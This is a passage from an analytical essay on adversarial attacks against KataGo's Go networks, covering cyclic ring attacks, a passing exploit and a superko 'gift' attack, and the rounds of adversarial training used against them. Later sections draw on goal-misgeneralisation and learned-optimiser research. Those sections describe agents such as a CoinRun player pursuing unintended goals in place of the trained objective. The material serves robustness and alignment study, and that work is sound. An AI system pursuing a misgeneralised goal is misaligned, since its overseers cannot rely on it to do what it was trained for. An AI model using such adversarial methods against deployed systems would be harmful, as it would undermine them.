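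The first Monte Carlo Go programs did not have this problem. Plaat recounts that they had no evaluation function and instead played random moves until the game ended, then scored the result by the rules. Random players seldom attack or defend precisely, however, so the score was often a poor guide to how the game would go between good players. KataGo's evaluations are far more informative in most positions, but when the value head misjudges a ring, no final count corrects it.

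When a victim does find the capture, it changes both its estimate and its choice of move, as a player would after realising that a group was in danger. This is only weak evidence for the objective reading, because hand-written code removes the captured stones and directs the search towards moves that lead to better results. The network only has to recognise who is ahead once the ring is gone, and it could do that on either reading.

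## Did training on the losing positions teach a general rule?

Further training is one way to test the two readings. What a network learns from some rings should carry over to all of them on the objective reading, but only to similar ones on the pattern reading. KataGo's developers have trained their networks on ring positions since December 2022, and Tseng and colleagues trained their own network by a different method. Both defences stopped the attacks they were aimed at but failed against new versions of them.

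### KataGo's own defence

At first, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. They added more positions as players online found other rings of stones that KataGo misjudged, and the share of these games rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, and because the ring is already in danger, one side has a fair chance of capturing it.

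The share is tiny compared with the one the developers once gave to a single problem. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, describes an earlier KataGo run aimed at Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a famously difficult Go problem built around one huge fight. About 70% of that run's self-play games started from positions in the problem, and the other 30% were ordinary games that kept the network good at normal play. The main run has to produce an all-round player, so it can't devote nearly as large a share of its games to rings.

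The defence worked against the adversary that had prompted it. The attackers' page *Early adversarial training* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original adversary, even without search. The 2022 KataGo network, also playing without search, had lost every game. The new network had trained on hand-written positions, so it must have generalised at least from those to the rings that the adversary builds in real games. But the adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps.

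### Three renewed attacks

The attackers then resumed the adversary's training against the improved networks. They did this three times over the following year or so:

| KataGo network | Additional training of the adversary | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
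| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Training for the May 2023 attack continued from the original adversary, and training for both later attacks continued from the May 2023 one. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, including the earlier training, the adversaries in these three attacks used 13%, 13% and 9% as much computation as the networks they beat. Their estimate of the computation used to train KataGo is higher than the earlier one by Wang and colleagues.

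In the May 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues, the adversary still won by capturing a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. The result at 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games, so the true win rate could be from about 7% to 33%.

By December 2023, KataGo's networks had received more than twice as much training on rings, and the original adversary no longer won. Tseng and colleagues trained the next adversary over several months, repeatedly replacing its victim with the latest KataGo network. This adversary put almost the same arrangement of stones inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer rings that worked, so the adversary had to specialise.

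In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. It fell sooner than it had after the first ring positions were added. A network that had already learned a general rule about rings would probably learn a new kind faster. But an attack that always uses the same inside shape also takes fewer examples to cover, so either could explain the faster drop.

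For the third attack, the researchers went back to the May 2023 adversary and trained it against the May 2024 network. The adversary learned to build larger, oblong rings, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped. In one game on the team's page *Positional adversarial training*, the victim, using 65,536 visits per move, made the losing mistake at move 198 by completing its ring, which the adversary captured at move 233.

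Each win rate is a lower bound that depends on how well one adversary learned, so the rise from one attack to the next at 4,096 visits doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse. At 65,536 visits, the large-ring adversary beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary was held back by a long curriculum and by a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve on.

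The large-ring attack also works against older networks, so the weakness to large rings must have existed before February 2024. These results suggest that training on one kind of ring failed to fix this weakness, rather than creating it by shifting the error from one kind of ring to another.

### What a human needed to beat the defended networks

Pelrine learned both of the later attacks and used them by hand against the December 2023 network. The version with the fixed inside shape took more than 20 attempts to succeed, at 512 visits. The large-ring version succeeded on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

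Most of the failed attempts with the fixed shape failed at the end, when KataGo detected the danger in time. In the game where the attack worked, Pelrine used a distraction. A tail of stones trailed from KataGo's ring, and at move 277 Pelrine threatened to cut it off with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail and played elsewhere, apparently because it had detected that connecting the tail would lose the whole ring. At move 280 it had one more chance to save the ring by capturing part of the inside group, but it didn't take it.

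In the game with the large ring, KataGo again responded to the danger only in part. At move 142 it played to make an eye for the ring, while there were still points to take elsewhere and the ring could have escaped in several directions. It later let Pelrine wall the ring in, and at move 232 it missed a way to reach a local stalemate that would have saved the ring. The 2022 KataGo network typically ignored its ring until it was too late. The newer network seems to have learned that such groups can be in trouble, but not how to judge how much trouble they are in. Two games are weak evidence, though, and the search may have found these moves without much help from the network.

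### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether repeating the cycle would use up the attacks. They started with the original cyclic adversary and the 2022 KataGo network as its victim. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then froze it and trained the adversary to beat it.

During the victim's training, 18% of its games were against a frozen copy of the adversary, and the rest were self-play. That is 225 times the share that KataGo's developers started with. The method needs no expert to choose positions, but it uses more games, because each game starts from an empty board and the network learns nothing about rings until one forms. The researchers chose 18% after trial runs in which much more adversary data made the network clearly weaker at ordinary Go, and much less made it slower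 to learn the defence. The final victim still lost some strength at ordinary Go. It won 34% of its games against the 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the adversary took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In each round the victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary's general play was very weak.

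The adversary always returned to rings, but their form changed. In the first round, it put a small living group inside the ring and encouraged the victim to make an eye. In the second, the inside group was very large. In the fourth to sixth rounds, the adversary staked out territory and let the victim invade, so that the victim cut off the inside group and closed the ring around it. In the seventh and eighth, the inside group usually involved one or more kos. The ninth adversary also used kos at first, then switched to a small diamond of stones that the victim surrounded with a square.

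The final victim beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. That adversary had trained only against victims using up to 512 visits.

A real attacker would not have the intermediate networks to practise on, so the researchers trained two further adversaries directly against the final victim. One started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it had settled on rings, but still found a cyclic attack. After 1,401 GPU-days of training in total, less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished original adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both had stopped improving by the time these results were measured.

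*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same team, says that these defences make new attacks take more compute to find. That seems true when the victim searches a lot. At low search, the final victim was, if anything, an easier target than the undefended network. The adversary that started from the early checkpoint was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, while the original adversary took longer to learn to exploit the undefended network.

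Without the ninth adversary's results, the weak results at 4,096 visits would suggest good protection. An attack can fail because the victim is robust or because the adversary got stuck, and it is hard to tell which during training. The adversaries trained against the victims of the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did badly, so those victims also looked robust, but the ninth adversary later beat all three.

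### What carried over and what did not

Both kinds of training gave the networks lasting protection against the attacks they were trained on. In the nine-round experiment, each victim still beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. The victims could have done this without learning a general rule about rings, because the training data still included games from every earlier round, so they never had to retain a defence without further training on it.

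Search also protects a defended network more than an undefended one. Using sixteen times as many visits cut the renewed attack's success rate against the December 2023 network from 65% to 27%, whereas the 2022 network still lost most of its games with ten million visits. This may be because the defended network recognises a doomed ring a few moves before the capture, so the search can reach positions that the network judges correctly.

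The nine-round victims fit this explanation. They stayed vulnerable when they searched very little, but with 16 visits or more they usually beat the adversary they had trained against. Throughout the last round, the victim won about 97% of its training games at 300 visits, while its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%. The network's preferred move was apparently still wrong fairly often, but a short search was enough to correct it.

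Extra search helps the victims less against new attacks than against copies of themselves. Tseng and colleagues compared each victim's results against the adversaries with its results against a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search. The victims needed to add more search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome their own copies. This is strange because the victims are superhuman and the adversaries are very weak players.

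The training did not reliably carry over to rings of another size or with other stones inside. These differences hardly matter to people, because the same defence works against all the cyclic attacks with solid rings. The defender captures the stones inside, which have few liberties and no way to escape, before the opponent fills the ring's last liberty. The researchers estimate that an amateur who took over at the right moment would find a correct defence virtually every time.

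A program is "human-robust" if no observer could pick moments at which an ordinarily skilled human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The word "intentionally" excludes doing better by luck. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to defeat a cyclic attack. They lose this protection once they learn that the captures are unnecessary and stop making them.

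A network could get the same lucky protection by learning to capture the inside stones whenever a certain shape appears, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

### More cases or part of a rule

This record has two possible explanations. The network may have learned only about particular rings, so each new kind needs its own examples. Or it may have learned a rule that is correct for many rings, and the attackers keep finding rings it doesn't cover.

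Wu favours something like the second interpretation. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a reader pointed out that the attack on the transformer looked quite different from the others. Wu answered that little can be concluded from which variant an adversary ends up with, because ring fights differ in too many ways and an adversary that already wins by exploiting one weakness has no incentive to find another.

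He lists many differences. The ring can be large or small, with its stones solidly or loosely connected. It can have a big eye of four or more points, a smaller eye or none, and these lead to different fights. The group inside it can be alive, dead or unsettled, and there can be another ring inside the first. The ring may be in a capturing race with an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both. The number of liberties varies by group, and some liberties may depend on a ko or need a preparatory move before the opponent can fill them.

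Suppose, for illustration, that there are three sizes, three kinds of eye, two kinds of connection, three possibilities for the inside group and two types of fight. That makes 108 combinations, or 55,296 if three groups are involved and each can have one to eight liberties. A few hand-written positions, or nine adversaries that each repeat one shape, can cover only a small part of these.

Wu's argument shows why an adversary's high win rate is weak evidence that a network hasn't learned a partial rule. If the network judged 99% of all kinds of ring correctly, an adversary that could reliably steer games into the remaining 1% could still win most of them. Its record would look much like one against a network that had learned nothing general.

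Variety alone may not explain the failure. Capturing races without rings vary just as much, and Wu says many are difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives, yet KataGo learns to handle them reasonably well. If the network treated a ring like any other group, it could use what it knows about ordinary races and would have little left to learn. Wu says too little of this knowledge transfers. So even on his account, the network's knowledge of fights is partly tied to the shapes it learned from, as in the pattern reading.

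If Wu is right about double counting, the best repair would be a correct count, which would help with every ring at once. But on the objective reading, training only has to reduce the loss on the rings in the data, and learning a set of exceptions ("a ring like this is weaker than it looks") may be easier than learning to count differently. In that case, the network would keep its faulty count and add more and more exceptions.

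### A test that could separate them

Researchers could test whether the network stored individual cases or learned a partial rule by keeping some kinds of ring out of the training data. They would build a large collection of positions that varies the features on Wu's list one at a time, and train on some combinations but not others, leaving out, for example, every ring above a certain size. Then they would check how the network evaluates the omitted rings without search, for instance by looking at its prediction of who will own the ring's stones.

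If the network had only stored more cases, it would make fewer errors on rings close to its training examples and about as many as before on other rings. If it was learning a rule, it would also improve on kinds of ring it had never trained on, and it would need fewer examples to learn each new kind. The test positions would have to come from a fixed collection, because an adversary would pick out the worst ones. The collection should also include matching positions with a broken ring, to show whether the network had learned about rings or had just become more pessimistic about large groups.

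No such test seems to have been published. The closest result comes from the large-ring adversary, which beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits and the May 2024 network in 56%, even though the later network had trained on more ring positions. This gives no sign that the added positions helped with larger rings, but the adversary had trained specifically against the May 2024 network, which could hide a real improvement.

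Attacks seem to have become harder to find over the nine-round experiment. In the first round, the adversary needed 238 GPU-days to progress to victims with 1,024 visits. In the fifth, it used 862 GPU-days and got no further than 32 visits, and in the ninth it took 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512. This would happen if the victim's knowledge covered more and more rings, but also if the victim were just learning more separate cases. The researchers also changed several settings along the way, including some that made the victim play more strongly during the adversary's training.

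### KataGo's networks in 2026

Today's networks are much stronger than any these attacks were tested on. The KataGo project released a larger and stronger type of network in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues kept to the smaller type because supporting the new one would have taken extra engineering work.

In April 2026, KataGo began using a very strong large network for self-play, which a contributor had trained with the company ZhiziGo. The transformers have since replaced it for self-play, and one of them is now the highest-rated network. KataGo's developers say that training problems probably still keep the transformers below their potential strength, and they are testing possible fixes.

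These ratings come from about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks. The developers try to include a variety of networks so that rock-paper-scissors results don't distort the ratings. But none of these networks was trained to exploit the others, so the ratings don't measure how well a network handles rings.

The developers have continued to work on such errors. An April 2025 entry on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that a privately tuned network might fall behind the official ones on blind spots and misjudged positions, because training on these was still going on that year. The entry gives no results for rings, and there seems to be no published attack on any KataGo network newer than May 2024, so how well the current networks withstand a cyclic attack is unmeasured. Renewed attacks beat all three of the defended networks tested earlier, so the safer guess is that a new adversary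 would find a weakness. This is only a guess, because the networks have since changed in size and design and have had two more years of training.

### Training against many opponents

Other training methods might find ring attacks without people identifying them first. One is league training, which keeps a population of opponents, some of which can be trained only to exploit the main player. DeepMind used this approach for the computer game StarCraft II. A related method, PSRO, repeatedly adds a new strategy trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. Tseng and colleagues consider such methods promising, but nobody seems to have trained a superhuman Go program with one and then attacked it.

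A league whose members look for weaknesses might need too much compute, since finding weaknesses used by far the most compute in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues therefore also call for attack methods that need less compute, which would make it possible to train against many more adversaries. They suggest updating the victim while the attacker is still learning, too, so that the attacker never gets a fixed target.

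DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a different remedy. Self-play can cycle, with each new strategy beating the last and then losing to an older one. DeepNash counteracts this by pulling its strategy towards a reference, a saved earlier version. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared this with pulling towards a running average of all earlier versions, using small matrix games and board games such as Connect Four and Othello. Both methods were much more stable than self-play without a moving reference, but they had an advantage only in games where plain self-play cycles. Rings may be a different problem. If KataGo misjudges them because they hardly ever appear in its games, steadying the learning process will help only if it also leads the program to build rings and capture them.

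## Do the networks respond to the rules that decide who has won?

Two of the exploits against KataGo do not involve a ring. In the passing exploit, the program passes while it is behind on points, and the game ends. In the gift attack, it gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it from taking one back. Each result depends on a rule whose setting the network receives as input. These failures therefore test more directly than the ring positions whether the network's judgements depend on what counts as a win.

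### Passing while behind on the count

KataGo trains on variants of the Tromp-Taylor rules. *The game of Go*, by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, sets out the whole game in ten short rules. They use the area scoring described in the first section. After two passes in a row, the players score the board as it stands, including any dead stones. KataGo's version first removes enemy stones from areas that Benson's algorithm proves safe.

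The passing adversary takes one corner and scatters some stones through the rest of the board, which the victim controls. The victim could capture those stones, but while they remain, the empty points around them count for neither player, as in the five-by-five example in the first section. Benson's algorithm doesn't remove the stones because the area is too open. When the victim passes, the adversary passes too and wins on the count.

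This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. Wang and colleagues trained it in 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the GPU time used to train KataGo's network. Even without search, the network plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe, while the adversary loses to amateurs.

Much simpler opponents can exploit the same habit. A program that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network without search. Most of these wins came from the points White gets for moving second, which can decide the game when most of the board scores for neither player. An earlier KataGo checkpoint, also without search, lost every game to this program and to another that played random moves anywhere on the board.

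In the 250 sample games described earlier, the victim predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points. In the games it lost, that last move was a pass, and it was one move away from losing by about 86 points. A lead of 134.5, roughly 248 points to 113 on a 361-point board, is what a player would expect after assuming that the scattered stones would come off the board. Those stones do seem to be dead, because a victim that has to keep playing wins every game. Unlike with rings, where the network misjudges whether a group is alive, here it apparently judges the groups correctly but doesn't account for the fact that nobody will remove them.

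### The hand-coded rule and what search does

Wang and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a rule to the victim's code. After each search, the code prevents the victim from passing unless its only remaining legal moves, if any, are inside its own provably safe area. It also forbids moves inside that area, because a victim that can't pass could otherwise fill in its own liberties until it lost the area. The patched victim won all 1,600 test games against the passing adversary. It stayed about as strong at ordinary Go, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when neither used search.

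The patch ignores the score, so the patched program can lose games in the corners mentioned earlier, where whoever moves first loses stones. In one such position, Black leads by 8.5 points and only needs to pass. With 128 visits, the unpatched program passes and wins, while the patched program has to play in the corner and loses by 25.5 points.

A little search also removes most of the problem without a patch. The adversary won 15% or 88% of games against a program using 8 visits, depending on the type of search the adversary used. It won none against 32 visits, because a short search can reach the two passes that end the game. In the 15% case, giving the adversary more visits did not help. The exploit therefore reveals an error in the network that the full program seldom makes.

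### The objection that this is only a technicality

Human players would not normally claim a win in this way, because they remove dead stones by agreement before they count. *The game of Go* allows this as a practical shortcut, under which the game ends as it stands only after four passes in a row. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo had passed because it was following human custom.

Wang and colleagues reply that they configured KataGo for the rules it had trained on, and that it lost under those rules. KataGo has options that make it play more like a human, including one that makes it more likely to pass when a game seems nearly over. The researchers had switched these options off, and most of their games ran in a mode that does not support them.

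This reply establishes that the games were real losses but doesn't explain why the network passed. KataGo trained under a random mixture of rules. The rule set used in these matches was at least as common as any other, but Wu estimated that it made up only a few percent of the data, or perhaps 10 to 20% ignoring differences that should not matter here.

The same pass would have been harmless under some of the other rules. Under territory scoring, KataGo continues play through two more phases after two passes instead of counting the board. In the second phase, each move earns a compensating point, so a player can capture dead stones without losing points. Passing is also harmless under area scoring if the dead stones lie in a provably safe area. The network may have learned that a player who is far ahead can pass, but not how this depends on the scoring rule.

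If so, the objection explains why the network made the mistake, but it is still a mistake, because the network receives the scoring rule as an input. Researchers could check this by giving the network the same position under area and territory scoring and comparing how likely it is to pass. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest a broader cause, that these games look very different from self-play games.

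### How the gift attack works

The gift attack depends on the ban on repeating a position, which has several versions. The Tromp-Taylor rules use positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones on the whole board. Situational superko forbids such a move only if the same player would be next to move as before. A simple ko rule only stops a player from immediately taking back a single stone in an ordinary ko.

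The difference matters in a shape called "sending two, returning one". In the corner below, Black is the adversary and White is the victim. Black's group continues upwards and has one eye elsewhere, and safe white stones surround it.

```
3   B  B  B  W  .
2   B  B  W  W  .
1   .  W  .  W  .
    a  b  c  d  e
```

Black's group needs a second eye and can't make one here if White answers correctly. If Black plays at a1, White connects at c1. If Black plays at c1, the stone has no liberties and captures nothing. White can safely play elsewhere, so the group is dead. The trouble starts if White adds a stone in the corner:

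1. White plays at a1. The two white stones at a1 and b1 now have a single liberty, at c1.
2. Black plays at c1 and captures both.
3. White would like to play at b1, which would capture the black stone at c1. But this would leave one white stone at b1, with a1 and c1 empty, exactly as in the diagram.

Positional superko forbids White's third move. Black can then play at b1 and enclose a1 as a second eye, which saves the whole group. White's only chance is to make a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, because the extra stones would change the board and make the recapture legal.

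Under situational superko, White can recapture immediately because the recapture repeats the original position with Black to move instead of White. The simple ko rule also allows it, because the repeated position is three moves old. The group is then dead again and White has gained nothing, so the gift amounts to a harmless pass under these two rules, though it is disastrous under the third. Tseng and colleagues call the gift strange because it would not benefit the victim even if no superko rule applied.

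A human defends by not offering the gift, for example by connecting at c1. While drafting KataGo's rules, Wu (writing as lightvector) said that the main reason to try the sequence was to keep a game from ending.

### The attack in games

The gift adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 512 visits, well above the number at which that network becomes superhuman. Its training started from the early checkpoint mentioned in the previous section and took 6% as much computation as the victim's.

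*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the victim estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it first offered two stones, which was still harmless, and it repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top, so that another such offer would let it save its dead group. The victim offered two stones again at move 344. The adversary captured them, the superko rule barred the recapture, and at move 347 the group had two eyes. The victim still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and lost by 10.5 points.

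The attack loses effectiveness faster than the cyclic attacks do as the victim searches more. Kellin Pelrine reproduced it by hand against the same network at 1 visit, after preparing three places where KataGo could offer a gift. The first gift came at move 177, but Pelrine didn't take the stones because KataGo had a threat nearby that could have made the recapture legal. Two later gifts, at moves 193 and 215, decided the game. In several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine set up the positions easily, but KataGo never offered the stones.

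Search helps because the blind spot is only two or three moves deep and the engine enforces the superko rule within the search tree, but 512 visits were usually not enough against the trained adversary. Wu found that the policy and value heads share the blind spot, so both mislead the search, as they do with rings.

### Changing the rule and leaving the stones alone

Wu also changed the superko setting in positions from the gift attack and looked at the network's raw outputs. The predictions did not change, although the network's inputs include both this setting and the moves that superko makes illegal.

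How much this shows depends on the position. In the diagram above, White should win the corner under any of the rules by not making the gift, so a good value estimate would be the same under all of them, although the probability of playing at a1 should fall under positional superko. Once Black has captured the two stones, the rule decides whether the black group lives, so the value estimate should change with the rule. Wu gives no figures and does not separate these cases, but he concludes that the network shows no sign of having learned that the rule matters here.

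His explanation is that the type of superko makes no difference to the value or the best move in more than 99.9% of positions. The gift shape itself comes up reasonably often in real games after a different order of moves, when superko doesn't apply and the shape is harmless. Training therefore teaches the network that the shape is safe and does little to teach it the exception, which arises under one rule and after one order of moves.

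Experts on the rules had also treated the difference as minor. *The game of Go* says it matters only in extremely rare cases. In the forum thread *Superko differences* (2018), Wu asked for positions where the two kinds of superko lead to different results, and set this shape aside because the result is the same with correct play. A note to KataGo's rules says that a network trained under the simple rule should work fine, for all practical purposes, in an engine that bans the sequence. That is true if the network never offers the gift. The attack shows that a network can fail even after training with the ban.

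After Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training in February 2024, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The network may have learned how the superko rule affects this shape, or it may only have learned not to add the second stone. Repeating Wu's check on the newer network would help distinguish these possibilities. A network that had learned the rule should rate the gift as a serious mistake under positional superko and a wasted move under situational superko, while one that had learned only to avoid the shape would rate it as equally bad under both.

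Other positions would make a cleaner test. *Positions where PSK and SSK yield different results?* points to a related shape, "sending three, returning two", in which the choice between positional and situational superko changes the result. A network that took the rule into account should give different value estimates there under the two rules, before either player has made a mistake.

Changing a rule does affect a network's play if it changes the results the network trains on. Partway through its training, the gift adversary was using ko fights to prolong many games to the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues began to count these games as losses for the adversary, and the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero after they made the penalty larger than for any ordinary loss. The adversary did not need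 an input describing the new rule, because it learned from the new results.

### Ignoring a rule and misjudging a group

The network's inputs don't include whether a group is alive, so a player has to work it out, sometimes through a long fight, and can get it wrong while trying to win. Errors about rings are therefore compatible with the objective reading. The superko setting, however, is an input. If the network derived its evaluation from the conditions for winning, changing the setting should change the evaluation wherever the rule decides the result. The pattern reading predicts what Wu found, because an input that almost never affects the outcome has little influence on what the network learns.

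A defender of the objective reading can answer that the network still has to look a few moves ahead to detect that the rule matters. A person who had never lost a group to superko might also offer the gift, even though they wanted to win. This answer is plausible for the position before the gift but much weaker after Black's capture, when the input already marks the recapture as illegal and Black needs only one more move to make the eye. The network's outputs for that later position under both rules would therefore be the most useful evidence, and Wu's check would be worth repeating with published numbers.

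The superko result also does not show that the network ignores rules in general. The compensation White receives for moving second is another input, which KataGo's training drew at random with a mean of 7 points and a standard deviation of 1. A single point can decide a close game, so a network that ignored this input would constantly make serious errors. We should therefore expect the network to respond to the compensation on either reading. Only rules that rarely matter can distinguish the two readings, because training does not directly teach the network to respond to them.

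The passing exploit is weaker evidence than the gift attack because it works only when the network plays with little or no search, and nobody seems to have tested whether the network passes less often when the scoring rule makes passing dangerous. As with rings, an adversary selected the positions, so neither exploit shows how often the network makes such errors.

The two exploits involve superko, which limits which moves are legal, and the passing rule, which determines when the area is counted. Neither rule changes the central condition for winning, which is to have more area. A network could fail to account for both and still evaluate positions by who will end up with more of the board. The exploits are evidence against the idea that the network works out the consequences of whatever rules it receives, but they leave open a more modest version of the objective reading, in which it represents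 the aim of the game under the usual rules and fails to adjust when an unusual rule applies.

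## Do the failures show that the networks lack the aim of the game?

KataGo's defeats do not by themselves show that its network lacks the aim of the game, because a player who wants to win can still lose through lack of skill. They would show it if the network were skilfully working towards something else, or if nothing in it worked towards any result. Researchers have proposed definitions that separate these cases, and the answer depends on which definition we use and which part of the program we consider.

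### Failures of skill and failures of goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one in training. Getting stuck or dying would have been a failure of capability instead.

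To tell these failures apart, the researchers compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if the agent pursues some goal $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the agent only follows some fixed rule of behaviour $d$. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to its target's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this measure, and one that got stuck when its starting point changed had a 7% probability.

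In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues add the condition that the system must have been capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They take this to mean that it could learn to do so quickly compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal, but the system does not have to represent that goal internally.

The passing exploit fits this definition well. The network could have captured the dead enemy stones before passing, and the pass would make sense for a player whose goal was to lead after those stones were removed. But we could equally say that the network has the right goal and wrongly expects someone to remove them.

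Rings are harder to classify. In the nine-round experiment, training the victim took only about 1.3% of the compute that Tseng and colleagues estimate went into the 2022 KataGo network. That was enough for the victim to learn to beat each adversary, but not the next one. So the network could quickly learn to beat any one of these attacks, but we can't say the same about rings in general. It is also unclear what other goal its play would serve. One candidate is winning a version of Go in which nobody can capture a ring, but this seems a roundabout way of saying that the network treats rings as safe.

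The effect of further training also suggests a lack of skill. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The original levels fitted more than one goal, and a few examples were enough to show which was right. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the victim's games were against an adversary that built rings, yet the victim still lost to new kinds of ring. Go is much harder than CoinRun, so the comparison is rough, but a network that could already judge rings and only had the wrong goal should have needed less correction.

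### Which parts of KataGo could have an aim

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies a stricter test, based on what happens inside a system. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for ways to do so. If training produces a network that carries out such a search itself, the network is a learned optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

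The KataGo program as a whole passes this test, because its author wrote the search and chose what it maximises. But until the search reaches the end of a game, it depends on the value head to estimate that quantity. Hubinger and colleagues warn that when a system learns to predict its objective, the training data does not determine what it will predict in unfamiliar situations. In positions with rings, the search maximises an estimate that no longer predicts winning.

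For the program as a whole, the failure on rings is a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests a way to tell the two apart. It considers a planner that predicts the effects of its actions and then rates the outcomes. Improving the predictions helps if they are at fault, but it can make matters worse if the ratings are biased, because the planner then works more competently towards the wrong outcome. KataGo's engine already predicts the board exactly, so the fault must lie in the network. Yet looking further ahead reduces the damage, because the value head forecasts a result that the game eventually settles, and a search that reaches the capture can correct the forecast.

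Neither head contains a hand-written search, so a head could be an optimiser only if it had learned to search. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model of when training would favour this. Let $P$ be the total effort that training can put into the network, $N$ the number of situations that each need a different policy, and $x$ the amount of searching that the network does for itself in each situation. If building this ability costs $f(x)$, the total effort that benefits each situation is

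$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and a search worth 10 takes 200 of that to build. With ten situations, the total is 800/10 + 10 = 90 with the search and 1,000/10 = 100 without it, so the search is not worth building. With a hundred situations, the total is 18 with the search and 10 without it, so the search is worth building. Go positions vary enormously, which should favour learning a search, but KataGo already has a hand-coded one, which reduces the benefit of learning another. Some look-ahead may still develop. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents its own likely moves a few turns ahead.

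We also can't assume the two heads have learned the same thing. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. KataGo's heads, by contrast, err together on rings and in the gift attack. They may share a mistaken premise, but we would expect them to agree anyway, because the policy head learns from a search that relies on the value head.

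### The case for the pattern reading

The strongest evidence for the pattern reading is that KataGo's networks handle capturing races that trouble professionals, yet misjudge rings that an amateur can deal with. If the networks judged positions by how a capture changes the final count, many of these rings should be among the easier problems. Instead, the errors occur where training examples are rare, both on rings and on the superko rule.

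Tseng and colleagues write that the programs do not represent "a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn", even after training on many examples where it is critical. This is slightly overstated, because the 2022 KataGo network does detect closed rings, although it evaluates them wrongly.

Each defended network lost to a new variant of the attack, which also supports the pattern reading. A person who understood why the first ring died would not need to be taught about longer rings separately. The rule-change test may be the hardest result to reconcile with the objective reading, because the network's moves did not reflect a rule that it receives as an input.

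An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how a system can ignore information in its training data. Their agent earned a reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned no reward but protected it from monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. In training, only apples had earned a reward, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well enough in short episodes. KataGo's network could likewise do well in training while ignoring a rule that almost never mattered.

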